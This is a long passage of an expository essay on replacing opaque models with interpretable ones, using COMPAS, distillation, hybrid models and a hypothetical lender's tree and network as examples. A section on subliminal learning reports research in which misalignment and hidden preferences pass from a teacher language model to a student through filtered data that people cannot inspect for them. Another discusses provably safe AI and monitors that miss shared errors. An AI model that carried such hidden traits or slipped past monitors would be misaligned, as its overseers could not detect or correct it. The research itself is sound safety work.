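An explanation can also be wrong about which inputs a model uses. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS reoffending scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. This mistake is impossible when a tree makes the decisions itself, because its tests are the basis for them.

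Complicated models are also easier to use wrongly. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With seven inputs, the figure would be 7 per cent. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which the judge is supposed to take into account separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they could see at once in a readable model.

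Rudin's main example of a replacement is a rule list from an algorithm called CORELS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and she notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence against paying for a secret score but weak evidence about neural networks.

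Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This would turn the dominance argument into law, and the lender would have to retire its network. She also proposes a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would be easier to enforce, since a regulator could check that the company had seriously tried interpretable methods without having to prove that two models were equally accurate.

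Defenders of explanations reply that an approximate explanation can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts' explanations often don't match the process behind their judgements, yet people rely on them. They argue that a doctor who can predict how a system's output would change with the patient's data has some causal understanding of the system. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also holds that explanations need not be faithful to how a network computes. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that explanations of single cases can reveal details that a description of the whole model misses.

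These replies work best where the black box is more accurate. A hospital whose network finds more tumours than any readable model has a good reason to keep the network and explain it as well as possible. Rudin partly answers even this case by describing image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as a blue jay's head, and decide based on the similarities. These have been about as accurate as the networks researchers developed them from. If the readable model is at least as accurate, as the lender's tree seems to be, the usefulness of approximate explanations is no reason to keep the network.

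The replies also assume that the person giving an explanation wants to inform the person receiving it, but a lender and a declined applicant, for example, have conflicting interests. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that in such cases the provider can choose among many possible explanations of a decision without anyone noticing. It concludes that testing the decisions directly is usually better than testing the explanations.

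### Two proposals to use the student

Some researchers have suggested deploying a distilled model even though it was less accurate than its teacher. For *Distilling Black-Box Travel Mode Choice Model for Behavioral Interpretation*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) asked 1,163 people at the University of Michigan whether they would switch to a new on-demand transit service. Each person answered for seven combinations of travel times and other conditions. The teacher was a collection of 500 boosted trees, and the students were single trees with at most ten leaves. They trained one student for everyone and separate ones for people with different incomes or current means of travel.

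| Group | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 73.3% | 86.6% |
| Car users | 65.8% | 83.3% |
| Cyclists | 89.7% | 92.1% |
| Second-highest income level | 88.2% | 89.7% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the students might replace the teacher for cyclists and the second-highest income level, where they came closest to matching it. The teacher's lead may be partly due to how the models were tested. The team tested on one answer per person and trained on that person's other answers, so a model with 500 large trees could have learned to recognise individuals. It might do worse on people who were not in the training data.

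In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) trained a surrogate for a neural network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. The network had over six million parameters. The surrogate consisted of 8,922 linear models, one for each code, which predicted the network's output from the words in the summary. Wood-Doughty et al. suggest using the surrogate in place of the network where explanations are more important than accuracy.

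How much accuracy would be lost by replacing the network depends on the measure. The surrogate ranked patients for a given code almost as well as the network, with an average AUC of 0.901 against 0.906. But when each model's eight highest-scoring codes for a patient were checked, 48 per cent were correct for the surrogate and 70 per cent for the network. Ranking patients for one code only requires that code's scores to be in the right order, whereas choosing codes for one patient also requires scores for different codes to be on a common scale, and the 8,922 models produce their scores independently. A hospital needs to choose codes for each patient, so a committee that saw only the AUC would badly underestimate the loss.

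### Equal accuracy for everyone

For the tree to dominate the network, it must be at least as accurate for every group the lender cares about. Its overall advantage of two percentage points does not establish this. Suppose that among 100 new customers, only the tree is right about eight and only the network is right about six. The tree's advantage in this group is again two points, with a 95 per cent margin of

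1.96 × √(14 − (8 − 6)²/100) / 100 = 7.3 points.

The tree could therefore be five points worse than the network for new customers in general. To reduce the margin to two points at the same rate of disagreement, the lender would need about 1,340 new customers with known outcomes. With dozens of groups, it could never confirm the first premise for all of them. It could set a maximum acceptable loss of accuracy for each important group and require evidence that the tree stays within it, but this is a weaker standard than dominance.

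Rare but serious errors are harder to address because simplification tends to remove the rules that would prevent them. With Rudin's example penalty of λ = 0.01, each extra rule has to raise training accuracy by at least one percentage point. A type of fraud that affects one applicant in 1,000 can change accuracy by at most a tenth of a point, so a tree trained with this penalty would never add a leaf just to catch it. A network has no such limit on its size and may learn the pattern.

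The loss from one missed fraud can outweigh the tree's gains elsewhere. If the tree makes 20 fewer errors per 1,000 applications and each avoided error saves the lender €500, it saves €10,000. Missing one fraud that costs €30,000 would turn that saving into a net loss. Analysts can address this by weighting training cases by cost, but they need to know which rare cases matter.

A test on past applications may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the network makes a certain serious mistake on one application in 1,000 and the tree makes it on three. If these mistakes are independent, there is about a 22 per cent chance that the tree will make no more of them than the network in a test on 1,000 applications.

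Equal accuracy in the past also doesn't guarantee equal accuracy in the future. Some readable students have performed better than their teachers after a change of population, while some simplified transformers have performed worse than the originals. The lender can therefore show that the tree is probably better on average and not much worse for the groups it has tested. This may still be a good reason to switch, particularly if overseers can find and correct the tree's faults more easily. But the lender is then weighing benefits against risks, which the dominance argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

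### A tree with a thousand leaves

Even a surrogate of an interpretable type, such as a decision tree, can be too large to understand as a whole. A balanced tree with 1,000 leaves reaches each decision in about ten tests, so a credit officer can explain any single refusal. But no committee member could keep all 1,000 leaves in mind, or foresee the effect of changing a threshold near the top. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. Being able to explain each decision therefore doesn't make the whole model easy to approve or correct.

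Sometimes a tree is large only because the algorithm that grew it searched badly. Rudin notes that common methods, which add one condition at a time, might use 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS found the best possible rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute. More such searches are becoming practical. According to Vidal and Ferry, better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for one important class of these problems between 1,000 and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

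In other cases the problem itself needs the extra leaves. Zhao and colleagues' ten-leaf tree for the whole population captured only 30 per cent of the variance in the teacher's predictions. Separate trees for the six income levels captured between 34 and 80 per cent, but together they could have up to 60 leaves. The medical coding surrogate is a more extreme example, because anyone can inspect the weights for a single code but nobody could check all 8,922 models. Before claiming that its tree is easier to oversee, the lender should ask the people who will oversee it to predict the tree's decisions on new applications and find faults planted in it.

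### Whether readable models help people catch errors

Readability could still fail to improve decisions if people don't use what they read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions usually gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

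In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. They did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting those predictions.

The researchers also included apartments that the model badly mispriced. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people had the same result, with prices cut to a tenth to make them more typical of the United States.

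In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so they tested another 800 people and warned some of them that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't, but the researchers found no significant difference among people who had been warned.

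These participants were not trained overseers, and the model was a linear formula, so credit officers with a tree might behave differently. The experiments also tested people who used the model on one case at a time. The researchers examined the model as a whole, as an auditor would. They read the coefficients, noticed the high value of a bathroom, and invented apartments that would expose the fault, which they write would have been harder with a black box. Readability thus helped them examine the model, although it hindered participants who were reviewing individual predictions. A lender that deploys the tree should let its committee study every rule, but it might have credit officers assess each application before they see the tree's decision, and warn them when the application is unusual.

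Later experiments that Hatherley and colleagues review gave people explanations of black boxes instead of readable models, and the results conflict. In a 2024 experiment by Senoner and others, radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays with the help of an AI system. Highlighting the areas that influenced the system's output improved their accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Wang and Yin found in 2021 that explanations helped people predict how a model's outputs would change. But in other experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept a system's advice uncritically, or made people and AI perform worse together. None of this establishes that readable models generally help people catch errors, so the lender would have to test its own readable model.

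### What remains of the original after replacement

Replacing the network with the tree may not remove the network's mistakes, because the tree was trained on cases the network labelled. The committee can spot a strange threshold in the tree's rules, but it can't tell from the rules alone whether the threshold reflects real borrowers or an error in the network. To find out, analysts can compare each leaf's predicted risk with actual defaults, or train a second tree directly on the outcomes. The lender should archive the network and the cases it labelled, because without them nobody could trace the source of a fault.

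If a directly trained tree is as accurate and as short as the distilled one, the dominance argument implies that the lender should prefer it, because it has no teacher to examine. Rudin's case also favours the directly trained tree, since the models she recommends learn from data and she sees black boxes mainly as a way to find out what level of accuracy is possible.

Retraining can keep the network in use for years. Suppose the lender retrains the network on recent loans every quarter and distils a new tree from it. A fault in the updated network could then reach applicants through the new tree. The committee would have to approve each new tree before use, and also check the network and the cases it labels. Comparing two short trees is fairly quick, but retraining can rearrange the whole tree, because a different first split changes everything below it.

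The lender may also keep the network for cases the tree can't handle, such as applicants with missing data or those in leaves where about half the borrowers default. Suppose the tree refers 100 of 1,000 applications to the network, which gets 30 of them wrong, while the tree gets 85 of the other 900 wrong. The network then decides a tenth of the applications but makes 30 of the 115 errors, or 26 per cent. A committee that stopped overseeing the network because it was "only the fallback" would miss about a quarter of the lender's errors.

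### Traits that pass from teacher to student

A student model can pick up more from its teacher than the ability it is meant to learn. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except properly formatted numbers, then trained another copy of the same base model on the sequences. The student became much more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. A student also became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's reasoning, even though the team had kept only correct answers with harmless-looking reasoning. Neither language models nor people could reliably identify the hidden traits by inspecting the data.

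Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by approximately JΔ, where J describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

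Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind and illustrate it with a network that learned to classify handwritten digits without seeing any digits or any of the teacher's digit scores.

The theorem requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits did not reliably pass between models with different bases, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5, but they passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably came from the same earlier model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. A Qwen student of an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers chose tigers 2.6 per cent of the time, down from 8.4 per cent before training. *Subliminal Learning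 is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary because the student must connect the same patterns of numbers with the same preferences as the teacher does.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it isn't strictly necessary. They trained many small language models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with controls whose teachers had none.

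| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, compared with a matched control. Transfer between different models was real but much weaker, and the medians overstate it because they leave out students that failed to beat every control. For the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

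The same team also trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Much of the signal came from small probabilities that the teacher gave to animal names, which makes this form of transfer less mysterious. The result also shows that filtering the training text isn't enough to prevent transfer when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

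Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to a common training shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context: one student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the opening instructions from its training, but in 13 per cent without them. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, which a test for the teacher's trait alone would miss. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge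 that favourite animals are simplistic traits and that more complex ones need further research.

None of these experiments used a decision tree as the student, and the effect probably doesn't extend to the lender's tree. The theorem doesn't apply, because a tree has no starting weights to share with a network. The tree also only predicts default from an applicant's details, and every prediction it can make is visible in a leaf, so it can't pick up an unrelated preference the way a language model trained on numbers can pick up a preference for owls. It can still inherit bias in the network's predictions. If the network treats people from certain postcodes unfairly, the tree may do so too, through a test on postcode or on a correlated input.

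The finding matters more for readable replacements that are also neural networks. If a company built a sparse language model by pruning the original and then trained it on the original's outputs, the two would share a base model, and traits pass most easily between models that do. Reading some of the sparse model's circuits would not show that it was free of the original's unwanted tendencies.

### Replacing networks with code that can be checked

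In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a more ambitious form of replacement for AI safety. They would use neural networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, then run ordinary code in their place. The code would carry a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, and computers would not run powerful programs without one. They expect that such programs "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of networks seem too messy to verify. Even a program that nobody could read would be acceptable as long as a small, trusted checker confirmed its proof.

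*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) shows how the extraction could work for small tasks. Its system, MIPS, trains recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and store information in a hidden state. MIPS finds the smallest network it can that performs the task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and looks for integers or bits encoded in the hidden states. For example, if a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, MIPS fits them as 1.5k + 0.2 and replaces them with the integers k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. It then searches for the shortest formulas that link the inputs, states and outputs, and writes them as a Python program.

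Binary addition shows what comes out. The hidden states of the trained network form four clusters, which stand for the two values of the output bit and the two values of the carried bit. If a and b are the next digits and c is the carried bit, addition follows two rules:

output = 1 if an odd number of a, b and c are 1

next c = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1.

A programmer can prove that each step is right for numbers of any length by checking these rules for all eight combinations of a, b and c. Testing the network on examples could not prove this.

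MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples. The team left out tasks that the recurrent networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the success rate applies only to problems that suited the method. The tasks were also small, such as operations on one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers.

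MIPS is hard to scale up, partly because it interprets b bits by trying every way of matching the 2ᵇ clusters to strings of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. Better search methods could avoid some of this work, but a large language model is also unlikely to store its knowledge in a few clean bits. By 2026, the research on language models described earlier had produced small circuits for tasks such as closing quotation marks, and reliable descriptions of a minority of the weights in specially trained models, but nothing close to a program that could replace a commercial language model.

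Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing the code and proving it correct to be the hard steps. AI systems have since become much better at both, which makes the proposal more plausible than it was in 2023. Extraction may also be unnecessary, since an AI system could write verified code directly. But nobody knows of a compact algorithm for tasks such as conversation or recognising a face, and what the network has learned may be largely a vast number of small regularities. The resulting program might be as large as the network and no easier to prove anything about.

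Some researchers already doubted that such proofs were possible for very capable systems before this proposal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof about a system acting in the real world has to assume something about physics, and would lose its relevance if that assumption were wrong. It also quotes others who suspect that it is impossible to prove anything significant about an extremely complex system. These doubts are strongest for specifications such as "never harm people", which nobody knows how to state precisely. They are weaker for narrow requirements, such as preventing computer logins without valid credentials, which Tegmark and Omohundro propose as early goals.

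The lender's tree is simple enough for some useful proofs. Suppose the committee requires that higher savings, with everything else unchanged, never turn an approval into a refusal. A program can compare every approving leaf with every refusing one and check whether an increase in savings alone could move an applicant from the first to the second. Even a tree with 1,000 leaves has fewer than 500,000 such pairs, which a computer can check almost at once. The result would hold for every possible applicant, and this kind of oversight works even if the tree is too long for people to read. But no proof about the tree can show that next year's borrowers will repay as it predicts, because that depends on the borrowers.

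## Running both models and examining their disagreements

The lender does not have to discard either model. It could run both and treat their disagreements as a sign that one of them is wrong. It could do this in three ways, which put different models in service:

| Arrangement | What decides applications | What needs oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tree as monitor | The network decides them all, while the tree runs silently and flags disagreements | The network, and any reviewers who can change a flagged result |
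| Hybrid | The tree decides those it handles well, and the network decides the rest | Both models, each on its own applications, and the rule that divides them |
| Network as challenger | The tree decides them all, while the network flags disagreements | The tree, and any reviewers who can change a flagged result |

A model that only flags cases still has some influence because it determines who gets a second look. The committee should check that this model flags the right people, but doesn't need to examine it as closely as the model that approves and declines applicants.

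### Errors that both models make

On the lender's 1,000 past applications, the models disagree on 60, of which the tree gets 40 right and the network 20. If the network is in service, reviewing every disagreement covers 40 of its 150 errors. The review misses the other 110 because the tree makes the same errors. If the tree is in service, the review covers 20 of its 130 errors and misses the same 110. A hybrid that uses one model's output for each application would also make these 110 errors, since both models are wrong.

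Disagreements are still a good place to look for errors. The 60 flagged applications include 40 of the network's errors, while 60 chosen at random from the other 940 would include about seven. But a committee that took agreement as a sign of correctness would miss 73 per cent of the network's errors.

Reviewers also have to judge the flagged cases well. If they reach the right answer on a share r of the disagreements, the lender's total number of errors is

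110 + 60 × (1 − r).

The tree alone makes 130 errors, so the reviewers improve on it only if they are right more than two-thirds of the time. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, the lender makes 134 errors and would do better without them.

Agreement can also hold steady while accuracy falls, as in Eshbaugh's house-price experiment. Suppose a recession causes 50 more defaults per 1,000 applications, all among people whom both models approve. Each model then makes 50 more errors, but they still disagree on 60 applications.

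### Why a distilled tree makes a poor monitor

Distillation makes shared errors likely because analysts train the tree to reproduce the network's outputs, mistakes included. A tree trained on true outcomes has no reason to copy a mistake that only the network makes. If such a tree also made 130 errors and shared c of them with the network, the two would disagree on

150 + 130 − 2c

applications. The distilled tree shares 110 errors, which gives 60 disagreements. If the directly trained tree shared only 90, there would be 100 disagreements, and reviewing them would reach 60 of the network's errors instead of 40. The lender would pay for 40 more reviews to reach 20 more errors.

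If the two models' errors were independent, the models would share only about 20 errors. Their errors won't be independent in lending, because some borrowers default after an illness or a job loss that nobody could have predicted from the application. Both models also learn from the same records, so they may repeat the same data errors. Comparing the models can't reveal errors they share, and training the tree directly reduces the number of these errors but does not eliminate them.

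The lender can use past loans to count how many of the network's errors each tree would flag, and choose its monitor on that basis. High fidelity is a disadvantage here, since a perfect copy of the network would never flag anything. The lender should also check a random sample of the applications on which the models agree. With a sample of 200, it could estimate the error rate, about 12 per cent in this example, to within four or five percentage points. For recent applications, it would have to wait for the outcomes or have experienced staff assess them independently.

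### Distill-and-Compare

Comparing a distilled model with a directly trained one can reveal more than examining either alone. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) train one readable model to predict a risk score and another to predict the real outcome. If the score is systematically wrong about a group, the first model copies the mistake and the second does not, so the mistake appears as a difference between them. The method needs cases with their scores, outcomes and at least some of the inputs, but not access to the model that produced the scores.

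Both readable models are additive, with extra terms for pairs of inputs, and both learn from the same cases and inputs. If h_i(x) is the contribution of input i when its value is x, the auditor calculates

h_i(x) in the score model − h_i(x) in the outcome model.

A positive result means the score assigns more risk to that value than the outcomes support. The team retrains both models on different parts of the data to get a confidence interval for each difference. For two of the four data sets, the team first had to rescale the scores to rise in proportion to the log-odds of the outcome. The lender couldn't apply this method to two decision trees, because there is no obvious way to subtract one tree from another.

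Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 inputs each, the score model recovered these weights and gave every other input a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police said it used only eight of the 16 inputs they had released. The score model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex, although they were useful for prediction in the outcome model.

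Neither check used a score known to come from a neural network. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018) provides some evidence for that case. Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia patients' data after grouping measurements such as breathing rate into a few ranges. An additive student trained on the network's outputs recovered the boundaries between those ranges, even though its only inputs were the original measurements.

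The COMPAS reoffending score was a harder test because its owner keeps the model secret. The score model and the outcome model agreed on the effect of prior offences but differed on several other inputs:

- **Age.** The score model gave people aged 18 and 19 a low risk, while the outcome model gave the youngest people the highest risk. The models also differed for people over 70.
- **Race.** The score model gave African Americans a higher risk than the outcomes supported, and white people a lower one.
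- **Sex.** The score model gave women a higher risk than the outcomes supported, and men a lower one.

The fourth data set contained loans that the online lender Lending Club issued between 2007 and 2011. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than for later ones. The score model showed a much smaller effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update its score as conditions changed. A faithful copy of the company's model would have made the same mistake, so comparing the two would not have revealed it.

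These differences could also arise because the auditor lacks an input that the score uses. If the missing input also helps predict outcomes, the score model and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people, so the team tested whether the sizes of their errors were correlated. For COMPAS, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, the correlations were zero or very close to it.

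The COMPAS findings are therefore the least secure. None of the team's models, including random forests, predicted the ten-point score with a root-mean-square error much below 2. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of data is probably not the main cause of the error. The differences by race and sex could partly reflect an input that ProPublica never obtained. Past discrimination may also have biased the recorded outcomes, in which case a score could match them and still be unfair. The lender's own analysts have all the network's inputs, so they can at least avoid the problem of missing ones.

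### Sending some cases to the readable model

In a hybrid, the readable model decides only the cases it handles well. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, start with a black box that is already trained and search for a short set of rules to take over part of its work. A case that matches a rule gets the rule's prediction, and every other case goes to the black box. The search minimises

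error rate of the whole system + α₁ × number of conditions − α₂ × share of cases the rules decide.

A larger α₂ gives the rules more cases, usually at some cost in accuracy. Two of their hybrids had these results on test data:

| Prediction | Share decided by rules | Hybrid's accuracy | Black box alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 71.6% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Juvenile delinquency | 80.0% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

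The income hybrid made about 59 more errors than the black box on some 9,800 people. The delinquency hybrid classified only one or two more people correctly out of about 800, which shows only that using the rules reduced accuracy little or not at all. On two other data sets, about coupons and police searches, accuracy fell steadily as the rules replaced the black box in more cases.

The income hybrid has only two rules, and both predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the black box. One rule covers unmarried people aged 41 or under who have no capital gains and work less than 40 hours a week. If a lender's hybrid also had rules only for refusals, nobody could read the reasons for any approval.

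A hybrid isn't always better than a fully readable model. In predicting heart disease, a 19-input linear model had a higher AUC than some hybrids whose rules decided less than half the cases. Wang and Lin advise against such hybrids if the linear model is readable enough. So the lender should compare any hybrid with its tree alone, which already outperforms the network.

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, later made hybrids easier to control with a method that guarantees that the rules cover a minimum share of the training cases. The method can also find the rules first and then train the black box with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover. This raised the black box's accuracy on those cases by up to 2.27 percentage points, but an audit of the original black box would not cover the retrained one.

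Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, show how to convert an ordinary tree into a hybrid. The tree hands a leaf's cases to the black box if

black box's errors in the leaf + λ × number of cases in the leaf < tree's errors in the leaf.

Suppose a leaf contains 50 applicants, and the tree errs on 12 and the network on seven. With λ = 0.05, the left side is 7 + 2.5 = 9.5, which is less than 12, so the network handles the leaf. With λ = 0.12, it is 7 + 6 = 13, so the tree still handles it. Schwartz and colleagues also tested two methods that account for these handovers while growing the tree. Across 15 real data sets, the three methods' average error rates differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the lender could probably convert the tree it already has.

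The lender should make this comparison on cases that the network hasn't seen in training. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a hybrid may hand over the very regions where the black box has overfitted, because the black box looks unusually accurate there. The paper reports that the black box's error rate on the cases it receives can be more than ten times the simple model's rate on the cases it keeps. Some of that gap is expected, since the black box gets the harder cases. The researchers pass the harder cases through a series of small trees before any reach the black box, and they retrain the black box with more weight on cases in or near the region it has to handle.

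Hybrids also raise a fairness question that single models don't. Suppose the tree decides 80 per cent of applications from established customers and 20 per cent of those from new ones. The opaque model then decides most new customers' applications, even if both groups have the same approval rate. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measured such gaps by age, sex and race in four kinds of hybrid on three data sets. In several cases the gap approached 100 percentage points. The gaps were usually largest when the interpretable rules decided between a quarter and three-quarters of cases.

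Limiting the gap to five points during training greatly reduced it on new cases, with little effect on accuracy. The treatment of individuals was no less arbitrary, since equally accurate hybrids could differ on whether a particular person got a readable decision or was sent to the black box. An audit of a hybrid should therefore report how many people from each group each model handles, and each model's errors on the cases it decides.

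### When the tree misses a rare and costly case

Suppose the tree makes fewer errors overall, but the network is better at detecting a type of fraud that appears in one application in 1,000. Each fraud costs the lender €30,000, and wrongly refusing a good customer costs €500. The lender uses the tree to decide on applications and the network to flag possible frauds among those the tree approves.

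If only one alert in 20 is correct, the tree is right in 95 per cent of these cases, but the lender should still investigate the alerts, or refuse the applicants if it can't. Ignoring 20 alerts costs €30,000 on average, while refusing all 20 applicants costs 19 × €500 = €9,500. Reviewers need a separate instruction for these cases, because their general experience will have taught them that the tree is usually right.

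Automatic routing can fail for the same reason. Suppose a leaf contains 400 applicants, one of them a fraudster whom only the network would catch, and the two models otherwise make the same number of errors. Under Schwartz and colleagues' rule, with λ = 0.05, giving the leaf to the network avoids one error at a penalty of 20, so the tree keeps it. If the analysts weight errors by cost and the fraud counts as 60 ordinary errors, the network takes over the leaf and decides all 400 applications. Using the network as a challenger is better here, because the tree still decides every application that the network doesn't flag.

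The network is then partly in use, because whether it raises an alert can determine whether a loan goes through. The committee therefore has to oversee how well it detects fraud, but evidence will be scarce. A test on 1,000 applications would contain about one fraud, so the lender would need about 100,000 past applications to study 100 frauds. The COMPAS data have the same limitation, with only about 35 people over 70. Comparing the models also can't reveal frauds that both miss.

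### When reviewers always side with the tree

A reviewer examining a disagreement might see that the tree declined the applicant because of low savings and a long loan term, while the network gave a risk of 24 per cent without any reasons. The tree's reasons are easy to repeat to a manager or the applicant, so the reviewer may side with the tree every time.

If the reviewer always follows the tree when the models disagree, the tree effectively replaces the network, even if the network is officially in service. The models agree on 940 applications and the tree decides the other 60, so every final decision matches the tree's, including its 130 errors. Changing the network would change only which applications the reviewer sees, so a committee that still concentrated on it would be overseeing the wrong model. If the tree is officially in service, the lender pays for 60 reviews that change no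 decisions.

A reviewer with no other information can't do better than siding with the tree, which is right in 40 of the 60 disagreements. A reviewer who chose the network at random a third of the time would be right in only about 33, and the lender would make 137 errors. Telling reviewers to overrule the tree more often would therefore make matters worse. They need information that neither model had, such as a recent payslip or a telephone call to check an income. They can't tell from the tree's reasons alone when to overrule it, because those reasons are just as clear in the 20 cases it gets wrong.

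Experience may not correct the habit either, because the lender never learns whether declined applicants would have repaid. To find out, the lender could take the applicants whom the tree would decline and the network would approve, exclude suspected frauds, approve a small random share of the rest, and record who repays.

The organization running both models could also test whether reviewers are judging the cases or choosing the model they can read. For a random sample of disagreements, it would show them the application and the two recommendations without the tree's reasons or the models' names. If reviewers choose the tree much more often when they can see its reasons, but are right no more often, the reasons are persuading them without improving their decisions.
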